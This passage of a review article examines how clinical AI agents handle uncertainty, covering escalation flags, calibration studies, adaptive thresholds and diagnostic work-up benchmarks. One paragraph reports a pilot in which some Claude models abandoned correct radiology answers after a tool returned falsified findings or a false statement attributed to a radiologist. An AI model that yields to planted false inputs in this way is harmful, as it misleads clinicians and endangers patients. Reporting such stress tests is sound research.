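| Unreliable findings that it escalated | 66% | 84% |
| Unreliable findings on which it committed to a wrong call | 8.5% | 2.7% |

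An agent can catch more errors simply by escalating more often. For every 100 unreliable findings, the flag led this agent to make 18 more escalations and about 6 fewer wrong commitments, so about 12 of the additional escalations were unnecessary. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a missed escalation and 1 for an unnecessary one, the flag still reduced the total penalty. The agent also got better at choosing when to commit, as the share of its commitments that were wrong fell from about 25% to 17%.

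Much of this improvement came from the format. A flag based on the prediction alone, without dropout, raised the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points over raw numbers. With uncertainty included, the gain from the flag was 16 points. The two gains start from different baselines, so the 5-point difference does not measure what dropout contributed. The rise in AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77 is a better guide to that. A developer who has a classifier but no uncertainty estimate could probably get a large part of the benefit by turning the classifier's existing score into a flag.

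The definition of "unreliable" also favors the method. Hauke and colleagues called a finding unreliable if its dropout uncertainty was above the median, so half of all findings counted as unreliable by definition. The flag had little effect on the other half, so the drop in wrong commitments across all findings was roughly half the 5.8 points in the table.

All the images came from one hospital, and no clinician assessed the agent's decisions. GPT-5.1 also wrote the request notes that accompanied the X-rays, so the agent worked with simulated context. The reference answers were radiologists' grades, and the researchers counted even the borderline grade as positive. Some of the answers counted as errors are therefore disagreements about findings that the radiologist was unsure of too.

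### Following the flag

With the flag, the agent caught errors about as well as the logistic regression did alone. That supports leaving uncertainty estimates to the specialist model, but it also raises the question of what the agent contributed. A line of code that escalated every flagged finding would have done about as well and would work the same way after the vendor replaced the language model.

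Language models differ greatly in how far they follow a tool. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models yes/no questions about radiology images and then had a tool return a false finding. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 83% of its initially correct answers, and Claude Opus 5 abandoned 8%. But Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong in 16 of 18 cases, so it was no better at spotting bad tool results. When the same false finding arrived as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, Opus 5 gave up its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases.

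This was a pilot with 20 questions, and the tool reported findings rather than their reliability. Roy and colleagues also changed the source and the manner of delivery together, so their results can't show which mattered. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an agent will follow a flag just because GPT-5.1 did. A hospital that upgrades its model could go from an agent that follows every flag, including the wrong ones, to one that ignores them. Sending flagged findings to a radiologist automatically would avoid the problem.

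There is also evidence that agents can learn to use raw scores. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that combines the probabilities from several chest X-ray tools. The reward is 1 minus the squared error of the agent's final probability, plus 0.1 if the agent is right when most of the tools are wrong, or minus 0.1 if it is wrong when most of them are right. The trained agent outperformed the best single tool, which it could not have done by copying only one of them. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) similarly uses rewards to teach an agent which tool to trust for each type of question.

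Hauke and colleagues, by contrast, tested a prompted agent that had no practice with the numbers, so their finding may not hold for trained agents. However, *RadAgent*, a 2026 paper on a trained agent for chest CT, warns that such an agent may become suboptimal as its tools change. With a flag, developers can replace the classifier and refit the cutoff without changing the agent.

The experiment also did not test giving the agent the probability of error that the logistic regression computes before the cutoff turns it into a flag. An agent told "this finding has a 30% chance of being wrong" would not have to interpret standard deviations, and it could still weigh the risk against the patient's other results. The experiment therefore supports flags over raw model outputs, but not over calibrated probabilities.

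### Combining several signals

A flag on an X-ray finding covers one step of a trajectory. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute an uncertainty score for the whole decision. Their system, HetMedAgent, uses one small model to interpret ECGs and another to interpret reports of heart ultrasounds. GPT-4o combines their written findings to predict whether the patient will be admitted for cardiovascular disease within 180 days, and the cause and severity of the admission. On 613 cases from 514 patients, the average AUROC for these predictions was 0.671 without the specialist models and 0.798 with both. Cardiologists set the reference answers from the patients' charts.

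The uncertainty score is the average of three terms. In an invented case it might come out like this:

| Term | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 minus the higher of the two specialist models' confidence scores | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Conflict | Half of (1 minus the similarity in meaning of their findings) | (1 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 |
| Coherence | 1 minus the average similarity between successive steps of GPT-4o's reasoning | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

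The average is 0.3. The system sends a case to a clinician only if the score exceeds a threshold, initially 0.5, so it does not send this one.

Each term is a rough proxy. A specialist model's confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words it generated, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is different from the chance that the diagnosis is right. The first term uses only the higher score, so it ignores a very unsure ECG model when the ultrasound model is confident. ECG and ultrasound findings may differ in meaning without contradicting each other, because they describe different aspects of the heart. A chain of reasoning that repeats one mistaken idea would count as highly coherent.

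Even so, the score identified harder cases. With the moving threshold described below, GPT-4o's F1 (a measure combining precision and recall) for predicting admission was 0.890 on the cases the system kept and 0.543 on those it escalated. It is harder to tell which term in the score produced this difference. With the confidence term alone, the reported F1 was 0.763 on kept cases, 0.619 on escalated cases and 0.844 on all cases together. The overall figure is higher than both of the others, which could not happen if the predictions were the same and F1 was computed in the usual way.

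HetMedAgent also provides some evidence that language models can use raw numbers. Its prompt gives GPT-4o a numerical weight for each specialist model's finding. Removing the weights lowered the average AUROC from 0.798 to 0.777, and swapping them lowered it to 0.758. The pattern did not hold for the severity task, where swapped weights did nearly as well as correct ones and better than no weights.

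### A threshold that moves

After a clinician reviews an escalated case, HetMedAgent updates its threshold θ:

θ ← θ + 0.001 × (1 − 2m)

Here m is 1 if the clinician changed the decision and 0 if the clinician accepted it. Each acceptance raises the threshold by 0.001, so the system keeps slightly more cases, and each change lowers it by the same amount.

If clinicians change a share q of the escalated decisions, the threshold moves by an average of 0.001 × (1 − 2q) per review, so it tends to rise whenever q is below one half. At q = 0.4, 1,000 reviews would produce 600 steps up and 400 steps down, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

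The threshold's rise may slow by itself. As the threshold goes up, only the most uncertain cases reach clinicians, who will probably change more of them. The threshold then settles where clinicians change half of the cases they see. But if the uncertainty score ranks cases poorly, the share they change, q, stays at 0.4 however high the threshold goes, and the system eventually stops escalating.

Neither outcome looks safe. At the earlier costs, escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1/6. If clinicians change 40 of 100 escalated decisions and their changes are right, they prevent errors with a total cost of 200, while the 60 unnecessary reviews cost 60. The update rule then sends them fewer cases, even though their reviews were useful.

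Unequal steps would help. If each escalated decision that clinicians changed lowered the threshold by 0.005, and each one they accepted still raised it by 0.001, the threshold would rise only while they changed fewer than 1/6 of these decisions. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not weight errors by clinical severity, and they suggest adjusting the threshold for severity in future work.

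A second problem is that clinicians may accept a wrong decision. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a 23.9% rate of over-reliance (trust in an incorrect output) among physicians who used an agent. If 60% of escalated decisions are wrong and clinicians accept a quarter of those, they change only 45% of escalated decisions, so the threshold rises even though most of them are wrong. The rule also gets no feedback on the cases that the system keeps. If HetMedAgent is confidently wrong about a group of patients, no clinician reviews their cases and nothing lowers the threshold. Reviewing a random sample of kept cases would provide that feedback.

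The published test could not reveal most of these problems. Wang and colleagues put the 613 cases in random order and used the reference answers in place of clinicians, so the simulated reviewers never accepted a wrong decision. The moving threshold led to 97 escalations, compared with 114 at a fixed 0.5. Those 97 reviews could have moved the threshold by at most 0.097, which is too little to show where it would settle. They measured success by dividing the F1 on kept cases by the F1 on escalated cases, and this ratio rose from 1.468 to 1.679. The ratio can improve because the escalated cases are harder, even if the system keeps errors that a clinician would have caught.

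A fixed threshold at least doesn't drift. Islam (2026) proposes one for brain scans in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Uncertainty-Aware and Abstention-Enabled Acute Ischemic Stroke*. A separate module scores the uncertainty of each image slice, and the system abstains when the score exceeds a preset limit. Islam illustrates the idea with example cases but gives no performance figures, so the paper is little help in choosing the limit.

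Developers could instead derive the threshold from stated costs, as Song and colleagues did for Sentinel. *Learning When to Collaborate* (Hou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a language model that labels its own answers certain or uncertain and calls in other AI agents when uncertain. A correct answer earns 1 point if labelled certain and α points if labelled uncertain. A wrong answer loses β points if labelled certain and none otherwise. The model should answer alone only if its chance of being right is at least β / (1 − α + β). With α = 0.5, that is 0.67 for β = 1 and 0.91 for β = 5. Hou and colleagues note that their trained model may not follow this threshold exactly. A rule outside the language model would, but it would still need a calibrated estimate of the chance of being right.

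### Decisions without a specialist model

A specialist model could read the ECG of the man with chest pain and flag an unreliable result, but no such model exists for detecting whether he is playing down his breathlessness or whether the summary of his record is missing a cardiologist's letter. HetMedAgent's tasks suited this approach because every patient had an ECG and an ultrasound report, and the researchers had about 10,000 examples of each to train the specialist models. Fixed rules can cover some of the remaining decisions. For example, a program can check whether a tool's reply concerns the right patient, and the controller that Zheng and colleagues tested can overrule an agent that fails to escalate. But someone has to anticipate each problem and write a rule for it, and patients describe their symptoms in too many ways for anyone to list them all.

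A flag, like any single score, also leaves out the reason for doubt. A patient who moved during the X-ray needs another one, while an ultrasound might settle whether there is a very small effusion, but both findings would get the same "elevated risk" flag. A finding with a 15% chance of being wrong would also get the same flag as one with a 60% chance. Adding the probability and a likely cause would help with both problems, but the agent would again have more to interpret.

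Finally, a flag that works at one hospital may fail at another. If a different X-ray machine increases the spread for every image, the same cutoff could flag nearly all of them. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found a comparable problem with text. Calibration differed between drug labels and radiology reports in ways the same researchers had not seen with health records.

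Hauke and colleagues chose the cutoff that maximized sensitivity plus specificity, which adds another difficulty. That sum is highest when the system flags every finding whose chance of being wrong exceeds the average error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of findings, this treats a missed error as 9 times as bad as a false alarm. At a hospital where it is wrong on 20%, refitting the cutoff the same way would reduce the ratio to 4, although a missed effusion is no less harmful there. A hospital should therefore set the cutoff according to how bad it judges each kind of mistake to be. It would also need enough local images graded by radiologists to check the error estimates.

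## Whether a model's confidence tracks its errors in medicine

An agent can ask a question, abstain or call a clinician when its confidence is low, but this helps only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Rescaling the confidence scores afterwards doesn't remove this requirement, because it barely changes how right and wrong answers rank against each other. Most of the evidence comes from medical exam questions, where the model sees all the information at once and an answer key defines what counts as an error. A few newer tests cover complete work-ups of recorded patient cases, with more favorable results.

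### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Developers can ask a language model how sure it is. They can also look up the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, run it several times to see whether the answers agree, or search its written reasoning for signs of hesitation.

| Source of the score | What developers need | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output only | A few extra words or one short second call |
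| Token probabilities | An interface that returns them | Nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Agreement between answers | Text output only | 5 to 20 full runs |
| Hesitation in the reasoning | Visible reasoning and several hundred cases with known answers | One run, once developers have fitted the score |

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If the answer is a single letter, that letter's probability can serve as the confidence score. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) left out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not return these probabilities when the study began in 2024.

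Agreement needs only text, but there are several ways to measure it. The simplest is the share of runs that give the most common answer. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, also used a score based on entropy:

R = 1 − H / log₂ k

R is 1 − H/log₂ k, where H is the entropy of the answers over all runs and k is the number of options. Suppose a model answers a question with five options 20 times, choosing reflux 12 times and acute coronary syndrome 8 times. H is 0.97 bits, log₂ 5 is 2.32, and R is 0.58. If the other 8 answers are instead spread evenly over the four remaining options, R falls to 0.24, even though the model still chooses reflux in 60% of runs.

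In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer an ultrasound case once and 29 minutes to answer it 20 times. They found that about 10 runs were enough for a stable score, but those still took 16 minutes. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not lower the cost.

The fourth method, from Testoni and Calixto's *Mind the Gap* (2026), counts the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in a model's reasoning, then uses a regression on those counts to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Longer reasoning lowered the estimate for both models tested. More uses of "Wait" lowered it for DeepSeek-R1-70B but raised it for s1.1-32B, so developers have to refit the regression for each model.

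### What a stated 90% is worth

Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. This confidence was nearly always a multiple of 5 above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
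| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

About 72% of GPT-4o's answers passed the token-probability threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, and 98% of those were right. With stated confidence, about 62% passed at its own best threshold, and 95% of those were right. Both results are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions.

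GPT-4o's token-probability threshold rounds to 100%, so an answer with a token probability of 98% fell into the doubtful group, in which only 66% of answers were right. Little of the difference between the two confidence measures shows up in their Brier scores, which were 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. GPT-4o was right on 89% of the questions, so high confidence on either measure was usually justified.

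Newer models report confidence closer to their actual accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. In a second call, each model received its own answer and rated how certain that answer was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest at 0.127. Accuracy did not predict how well a model was calibrated, and Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration.

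This is progress in calibration, but Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so we can't tell from the study whether the models were less confident in their wrong answers. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, so assigning every answer a confidence of 0.91 would have given an overall ECE of about zero.

Calibration also varied by specialty, with an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they suggest that some preventive medicine questions may have less clear-cut answers. Some of the variation is noise. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always 0.9 would have an average ECE of about 0.024 by chance, which is more than half of the value for skin but only a sixth of the value for preventive medicine.

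### When the answer is longer than a letter

Testoni and Calixto compared the methods on ten open models and 1,810 multiple-choice questions, using the datasets' answer keys as the reference. The questions covered eleven specialties and six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and procedures. Agreement over 10 runs gave the best results overall. Most scores from a single run, including those based on token probabilities, did poorly on both calibration and discrimination.

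That seems to contradict Bentegeac and colleagues, but the two teams used different probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues took the probability of one letter, whereas Testoni and Calixto let the models write a longer answer and combined the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and 19 of them, which only complete the sentence, have a probability of 0.99. The average is 0.97 if the token that names the diagnosis has a probability of 0.5, and 0.99 if that token has a probability of 0.95, so the average barely reflects doubt about the diagnosis.

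Agents usually write sentences, and many reason at length before they answer. The probability of the final answer letter may not help much then, because a model that has just argued for option C will probably write "C" with near certainty. Measuring agreement between answers avoids this problem by comparing their meaning rather than their wording.

The score's performance still varied widely between models. In a test with more random word choice, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. DeepSeek-R1-70B also had the worst calibration of the ten models in that test, with an ECE of 0.119, although it had been among the best calibrated at the standard setting. A hospital that changes the randomness setting would therefore have to check the score again.

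Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model's confidence ranked its answers. In the same test, Llama-3.2-3B answered 42% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.87, while the much larger s1.1-32B answered 84% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.85. A small model probably answers the easy questions correctly and guesses at the rest, and guesses tend to differ from run to run. A stronger model's remaining errors may be learned mistakes that it repeats.

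The type of question mattered too. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained further on medical text, was the most accurate of the ten on questions about procedures, but its confidence on those questions was the worst calibrated and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Testoni and Calixto also measured agreement for GPT-4.1, whose AUROC was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. These differences are less reliable than they appear because GPT-4.1 missed only six or seven of the 106 psychology questions, so a couple of errors could change the 0.95 considerably.

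In speech-language pathology, the open models scored between 27% and 35% on four-option questions, and GPT-4.1 scored 31%. The answer key may be faulty, since models that do so well in other fields seem unlikely to know almost nothing about this one. GPT-4.1's agreement had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. With that ranking and 31% accuracy, its Brier score should be about 0.21 or higher, so the published average of ECE and Brier score, 0.016, can't be right. The calibration figures for the GPT models therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

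The hesitation score performed nearly as well as agreement across runs but needed only one run. On less common specialties, it still worked well for DeepSeek-R1-70B but brought little improvement for s1.1-32B. The score requires a model's full reasoning, which Testoni and Calixto could not get from the GPT models.

They also built conformal sets of answers from 20 runs per question, aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time. On about 870 test questions, the sets included it 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-70B but only 85.5% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B. Chance would explain a deviation of about 2 percentage points, but Llama's shortfall was 4.5 points. The calibration questions came from another part of the same exam dataset, so the shortfall suggests that two parts of one dataset can differ enough to break the 90% guarantee.

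### Mistakes that a model repeats

Agreement between runs can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. Han and colleagues tested this on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, with the society's official answers as the reference. Each model received the images and a line or two about the patient, and answered each case 20 times. The researchers also devised a score that multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence stated for it. An answer chosen in 12 of 20 runs with an average stated confidence of 80% scores 0.48.

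| Model | AUROC of first stated confidence | AUROC of agreement (share of runs) | AUROC of combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

GPT-4o gave similar answers across runs, but its most common answer was right in only 47% of cases. Agreement between its runs was statistically no better than chance at identifying the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first stated confidence did slightly better than either alternative.

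Han and colleagues conclude that the combined score is the most reliable because it was the only one to reach statistical significance in all four models, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-5's most common answer was wrong in 30 cases, and the 95% intervals around most of these AUROCs extend about 0.1 in each direction and overlap. The researchers also devised the score on the same 94 cases, and they call for testing it on others. The score is better calibrated because it multiplies two numbers below 1, and the product is smaller than either of them. This lowers every confidence and brings any overconfident model closer to its real accuracy. GPT-5's ECE fell from 0.206 for agreement alone to 0.098 for the product.

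*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions designed to produce repeated mistakes. Each contains a familiar cue and a fact that makes the familiar answer wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. About half include an option to seek more information.

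On Kim and colleagues' medical questions, five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs, and used agreement among a model's answers as its confidence score. All the leading models were overconfident, and the smaller ones even more so.

DeepSeek-R1's results on the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed show that a stable result can be a poor guide to whether a model is right. It was right in at least 11 of 15 runs on 45% of these questions, and in no more than 4 of 15 runs on 40%. Kim and colleagues call the second group "confidently incorrect", although it would also include questions on which the model gave a different wrong answer each time.

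The models in the study are all well over a year old, and later ones may answer more of these questions correctly, but the problem with relying on agreement between runs doesn't depend on the model's age. If training has tied blood thinners to brain bleeds, every run starts from that association, so 15 runs are closer to one piece of evidence than to 15 independent ones.

### Next-word probability and pre-test probability

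The scores discussed so far estimate whether an answer is right. Clinicians often need the pre-test probability instead, which is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result comes in. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a language model's probabilities can provide this estimate, using two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B.

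Researchers turned the vital signs, laboratory values and other structured data of 660 hospital patients into text and asked a language model whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Physicians had established the diagnoses by reviewing the charts. One method compared the model's probabilities for the tokens "A" (yes) and "B" (no), and another asked the model for a percentage. The two methods had average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51, no better than chance.

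The token method gave every patient almost the same probability, between 0.323 and 0.337. With Mistral-7B, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, and 0.21 for heart failure, which 11% had. The error was lower for sepsis because the nearly constant output was closer to the frequency of sepsis than to that of heart failure, not because the model was better at judging sepsis.

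Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the models learning next-word probabilities, which describe how a text is likely to continue. Estimating a pre-test probability, or how often patients with these findings have the disease, requires knowledge of real patients and of how common the disease is among them, which a model can lack even if it writes fluently about sepsis.

A conventional classifier trained on the patients' raw data did better on all three conditions. It had the advantage of learning from other patients in the same group, while the language models saw no examples. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the language models' internal representations of the text, it nearly matched the conventional one for sepsis. The useful information was therefore present inside the models, but neither the token probabilities nor the stated percentages reflected it.

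### Confidence after a complete work-up

The most favorable results come from agents that gather evidence before diagnosing. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that doesn't write text. At each step, a decision model called Jev assigns a probability to every available option, such as examining the abdomen, ordering a CT scan or making the diagnosis, and a fixed program carries out the most probable one. After the work-up, the program obtains one more probability, the agent's confidence in its diagnosis.

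Bao and colleagues tested an agent on the records of 546 emergency admissions to one Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. They left out patients whose history revealed the diagnosis and used the diagnosis recorded for the admission as the reference. They set the confidence threshold at 0.70 so that the agent would keep about half of the cases.

In the main run, 269 admissions passed the threshold, and the agent had diagnosed 265 of them correctly (98.5%). It was wrong in 67 of the other 277. The threshold therefore sent 67 of the 71 errors for review, along with 210 correct diagnoses.

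The audit traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report. Before the report arrived, the agent's confidence was between 0.23 and 0.47, and afterwards it was between 0.72 and 0.85. All four patients had problems around the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas:

- The agent coded a pancreatitis caused by gallstones as an inflamed gallbladder. It had not ordered the pancreatic enzyme tests.
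- It coded an inflamed gallbladder as gallstones without inflammation.
- It coded another inflamed gallbladder as a blocked bile duct.
- It coded bleeding into the abdomen, which a scan had shown the day after the patient's gallbladder operation. The reference was the inflammation that had led to the operation.

The last case is arguably a disagreement about which problem to code. When the researchers removed the imaging report and repeated the diagnosis, the agent got three of the four right. In the pancreatitis case, adding the missing enzyme result did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician.

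The agent's confidence also responded to missing evidence. Without the patient's history, its overall accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 59.4%, but it kept 35% of the cases, and 97.5% of those diagnoses were right. False normal results misled it more than the missing history did. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, the agent kept only 4% of the cases, and about one in six of those diagnoses was wrong.

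Zhang and colleagues instead measured agreement between whole work-ups. According to Bao and colleagues, Zhang's team adapted an earlier agent called MIRA to run on a hospital's own servers, and their best confidence measure compares the diagnoses from five work-ups of the same patient. Bao and colleagues ran the adapted agent on their 546 admissions with three language models, using Zhang's code for the measure.

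| System | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence | Errors in the 269 most confident cases | Cost for all 546 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care, one work-up | 86.5% | 0.83 | 4 | $1.31 |
| Five work-ups with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 0.83 | 9 | $103 |
| Five work-ups with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 0.83 | 5 | $346 |
| Five work-ups with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 0.87 | 3 | $399 |

The differences in AUROC could have been due to chance. At Zhang and colleagues' published threshold, their agent kept more cases (55% to 63%) and was right on 96.0% to 98.4% of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly more accurate than Decision2Care, so its five work-ups may still be the better choice where roughly eight extra minutes and 70 cents per patient don't matter. Decision2Care's developers ran this comparison themselves on past records, and nobody has yet repeated it with new patients.

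### Why the results differ

The mix of cases explains part of the agents' success. Of the 269 diagnoses that Decision2Care kept, 130 were appendicitis, and all of those were right. The agent hardly ever missed appendicitis, whatever its confidence. Excluding patients with appendicitis, Decision2Care kept 139 of 398 cases, or 35% instead of 49% overall, and 97% of those diagnoses were still right. A hospital with fewer cases of appendicitis would therefore have to review a larger share of the agent's work. An AUROC calculated over several diseases rises when confidence is higher for the easy disease, even if confidence doesn't separate right from wrong diagnoses among patients with a harder one.

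Exam questions and diagnostic work-ups also involve different kinds of doubt. An exam question supplies all the facts, so a wrong answer usually means that the model lacks knowledge or reasons badly, and it has difficulty detecting either problem. During a work-up, much of the doubt comes from test results that the agent has not yet seen. A model that has learned which test settles a diagnosis can detect that the result is missing. This may be why Decision2Care's confidence fell so sharply when the researchers removed evidence, and why its four confident errors followed reports that seemed to settle the diagnosis.

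The studies don't show how much of the improvement comes from newer models. Bentegeac and colleagues found that more accurate models ranked their answers better, but Testoni and Calixto found a very small model near the top. Jev also differs from the exam-tested models in how it produces its probabilities. No one has given the same current model both the exam questions and the work-ups and measured its confidence in all four ways.

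Finally, the studies measured different things. Boie and colleagues report calibration but not ranking, and Bao and colleagues do the reverse. The threshold of 0.70 for Decision2Care marks the more confident half of the cases, and a diagnosis at 0.70 does not necessarily have a 70% chance of being right.

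## How clinical agents fail when information is missing, false or changing

Two *Nature* papers from June 2026 report some of the best results so far for clinical agents. One describes MIRA, the agent that Zhang and colleagues adapted to run on a hospital's own servers. In that paper, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA on 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital's records, covering eight diseases. A second language model played each patient, using only the history in that patient's notes. MIRA questioned the patient, ordered examinations and tests, made a diagnosis, and entered prescriptions and procedures into a simulated record system. Its diagnosis matched the recorded one in 88.9% of cases.

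Physicians then worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same tools. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these cases. A group of four board-certified physicians was right in 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians in 71.1%.

The other paper describes AMIE, a Google system that manages patients over several visits. One part talks to the patient, and another checks the case against clinical guidelines. In a comparison summarized in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), AMIE did at least as well as 21 primary care physicians on 100 scripted cases. Actors played the patients by text chat. Reviewers judged AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' plan in 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

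Part of MIRA's lead may come from the interface. MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified physicians ordered 28%. Both had to pick tests one by one from a list of 246, without the ready-made panels that hospitals use. This is tedious for a doctor but not for software. The gap in accuracy was widest for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%), which doctors usually confirm by measuring a blood enzyme.

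### The objection from better models

If agents already do as well as physicians in these tests, and the underlying models keep improving, separate uncertainty handling may soon be unnecessary. A finding by AMIE's developers supports this objection. AMIE's two-part design and guideline checks improved results considerably on the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the advantage almost vanished on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, as The Decoder reports.

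But AMIE's extra components mainly made the model reason in steps and cite guidelines, which a newer model can learn to do without them. A model can't learn from training that a particular patient left out a symptom, or that the record system just lost an order. The objection has to be tested on cases where information is missing or wrong, and MIRA's test included few of them.

Ferber and colleagues kept only admissions in which the emergency department's diagnosis corresponded to the final one, partly to leave out patients whose first diagnosis was wrong because results were incomplete or pending. This rule excludes patients like the man with chest pain, who might be admitted with a diagnosis of reflux while his troponin is pending. They also dropped cases without an examination, blood results or the necessary imaging. This is reasonable, since nobody can be graded on a case that lacks the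 decisive evidence, but the remaining cases have fewer information gaps and wrong first diagnoses than those seen in an emergency department.

The simulated patients were also unusually reliable, giving consistent answers 99.4% of the time when the researchers reworded a question. The system held only the earliest result of each test, so nothing changed during a case. In the paper's supplement, Kather, whose group co-developed MIRA, explains that a test nobody had performed came back as "N/A" or with a note that it could not be done. MIRA was therefore always told which of its requested results were missing.

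Ferber and colleagues made some patients more difficult. They tested six changes in 80 cases each: switching the patient's sex, or making the patient anxious, convinced of being healthy, convinced of having cancer, able to speak only German, or able to speak only French. Average accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the change. They describe this as stable performance because no drop remained statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. But the interval around the largest drop, for a change of sex, ran from 2.5 to 17.5 points, so 80 cases are too few to rule out a serious loss.

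One result does favor the objection. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, a modified MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. It was cautious without any explicit estimate of uncertainty. But zero misses in 38 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

### What patients leave out

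In early tests, models were much less accurate when they had to ask for information instead of receiving it all at once. In *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic built by Schmidgall and colleagues, accuracy fell to as little as a tenth of what it was when the same kind of question came with all the facts. The journal version appeared in 2026, but its results include models as old as GPT-3.5, which diagnosed 38% of cases correctly when GPT-4 played the patient.

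*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) is a newer test that uses cases from *AgentClinic*. Five models at or near the frontier in early 2026 played the doctors, and Claude Opus 4.5 played every patient. Each doctor could ask questions for up to 20 turns but could not examine the patient or order tests. Another model, Qwen3-Max, judged whether the diagnosis matched the reference. The test had 85 cases, with 17 versions of each patient, so the five doctors produced 7,225 dialogues in total.

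With a cooperative patient, the five models were right in 69% to 91% of cases, so better models have narrowed the gap that *AgentClinic* found. But these figures are somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues removed the 22 of their 107 cases that none of the models could diagnose. If those count as failures, the best result drops from 91% to 72%. The removed cases required a physical examination or imaging, so they would have been a good test of whether a model reports that it can't diagnose a patient from conversation alone.

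Luo and colleagues then had the patient withhold facts. In one case of brief vertigo, the patient hid 9 of 15 relevant facts until the doctor asked directly, explained why the answer mattered and offered reassurance. This kind of withholding lowered accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

Asking more questions recovered some of what patients held back. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 normally asked questions for 17 or 18 turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 9 to 11. When the patient both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, the share of relevant facts the patient revealed fell by 12 to 14 points with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, and by 16 to 18 points with Claude and Gemini. An agent that estimates its uncertainty during the conversation could use that estimate to decide whether to keep asking.

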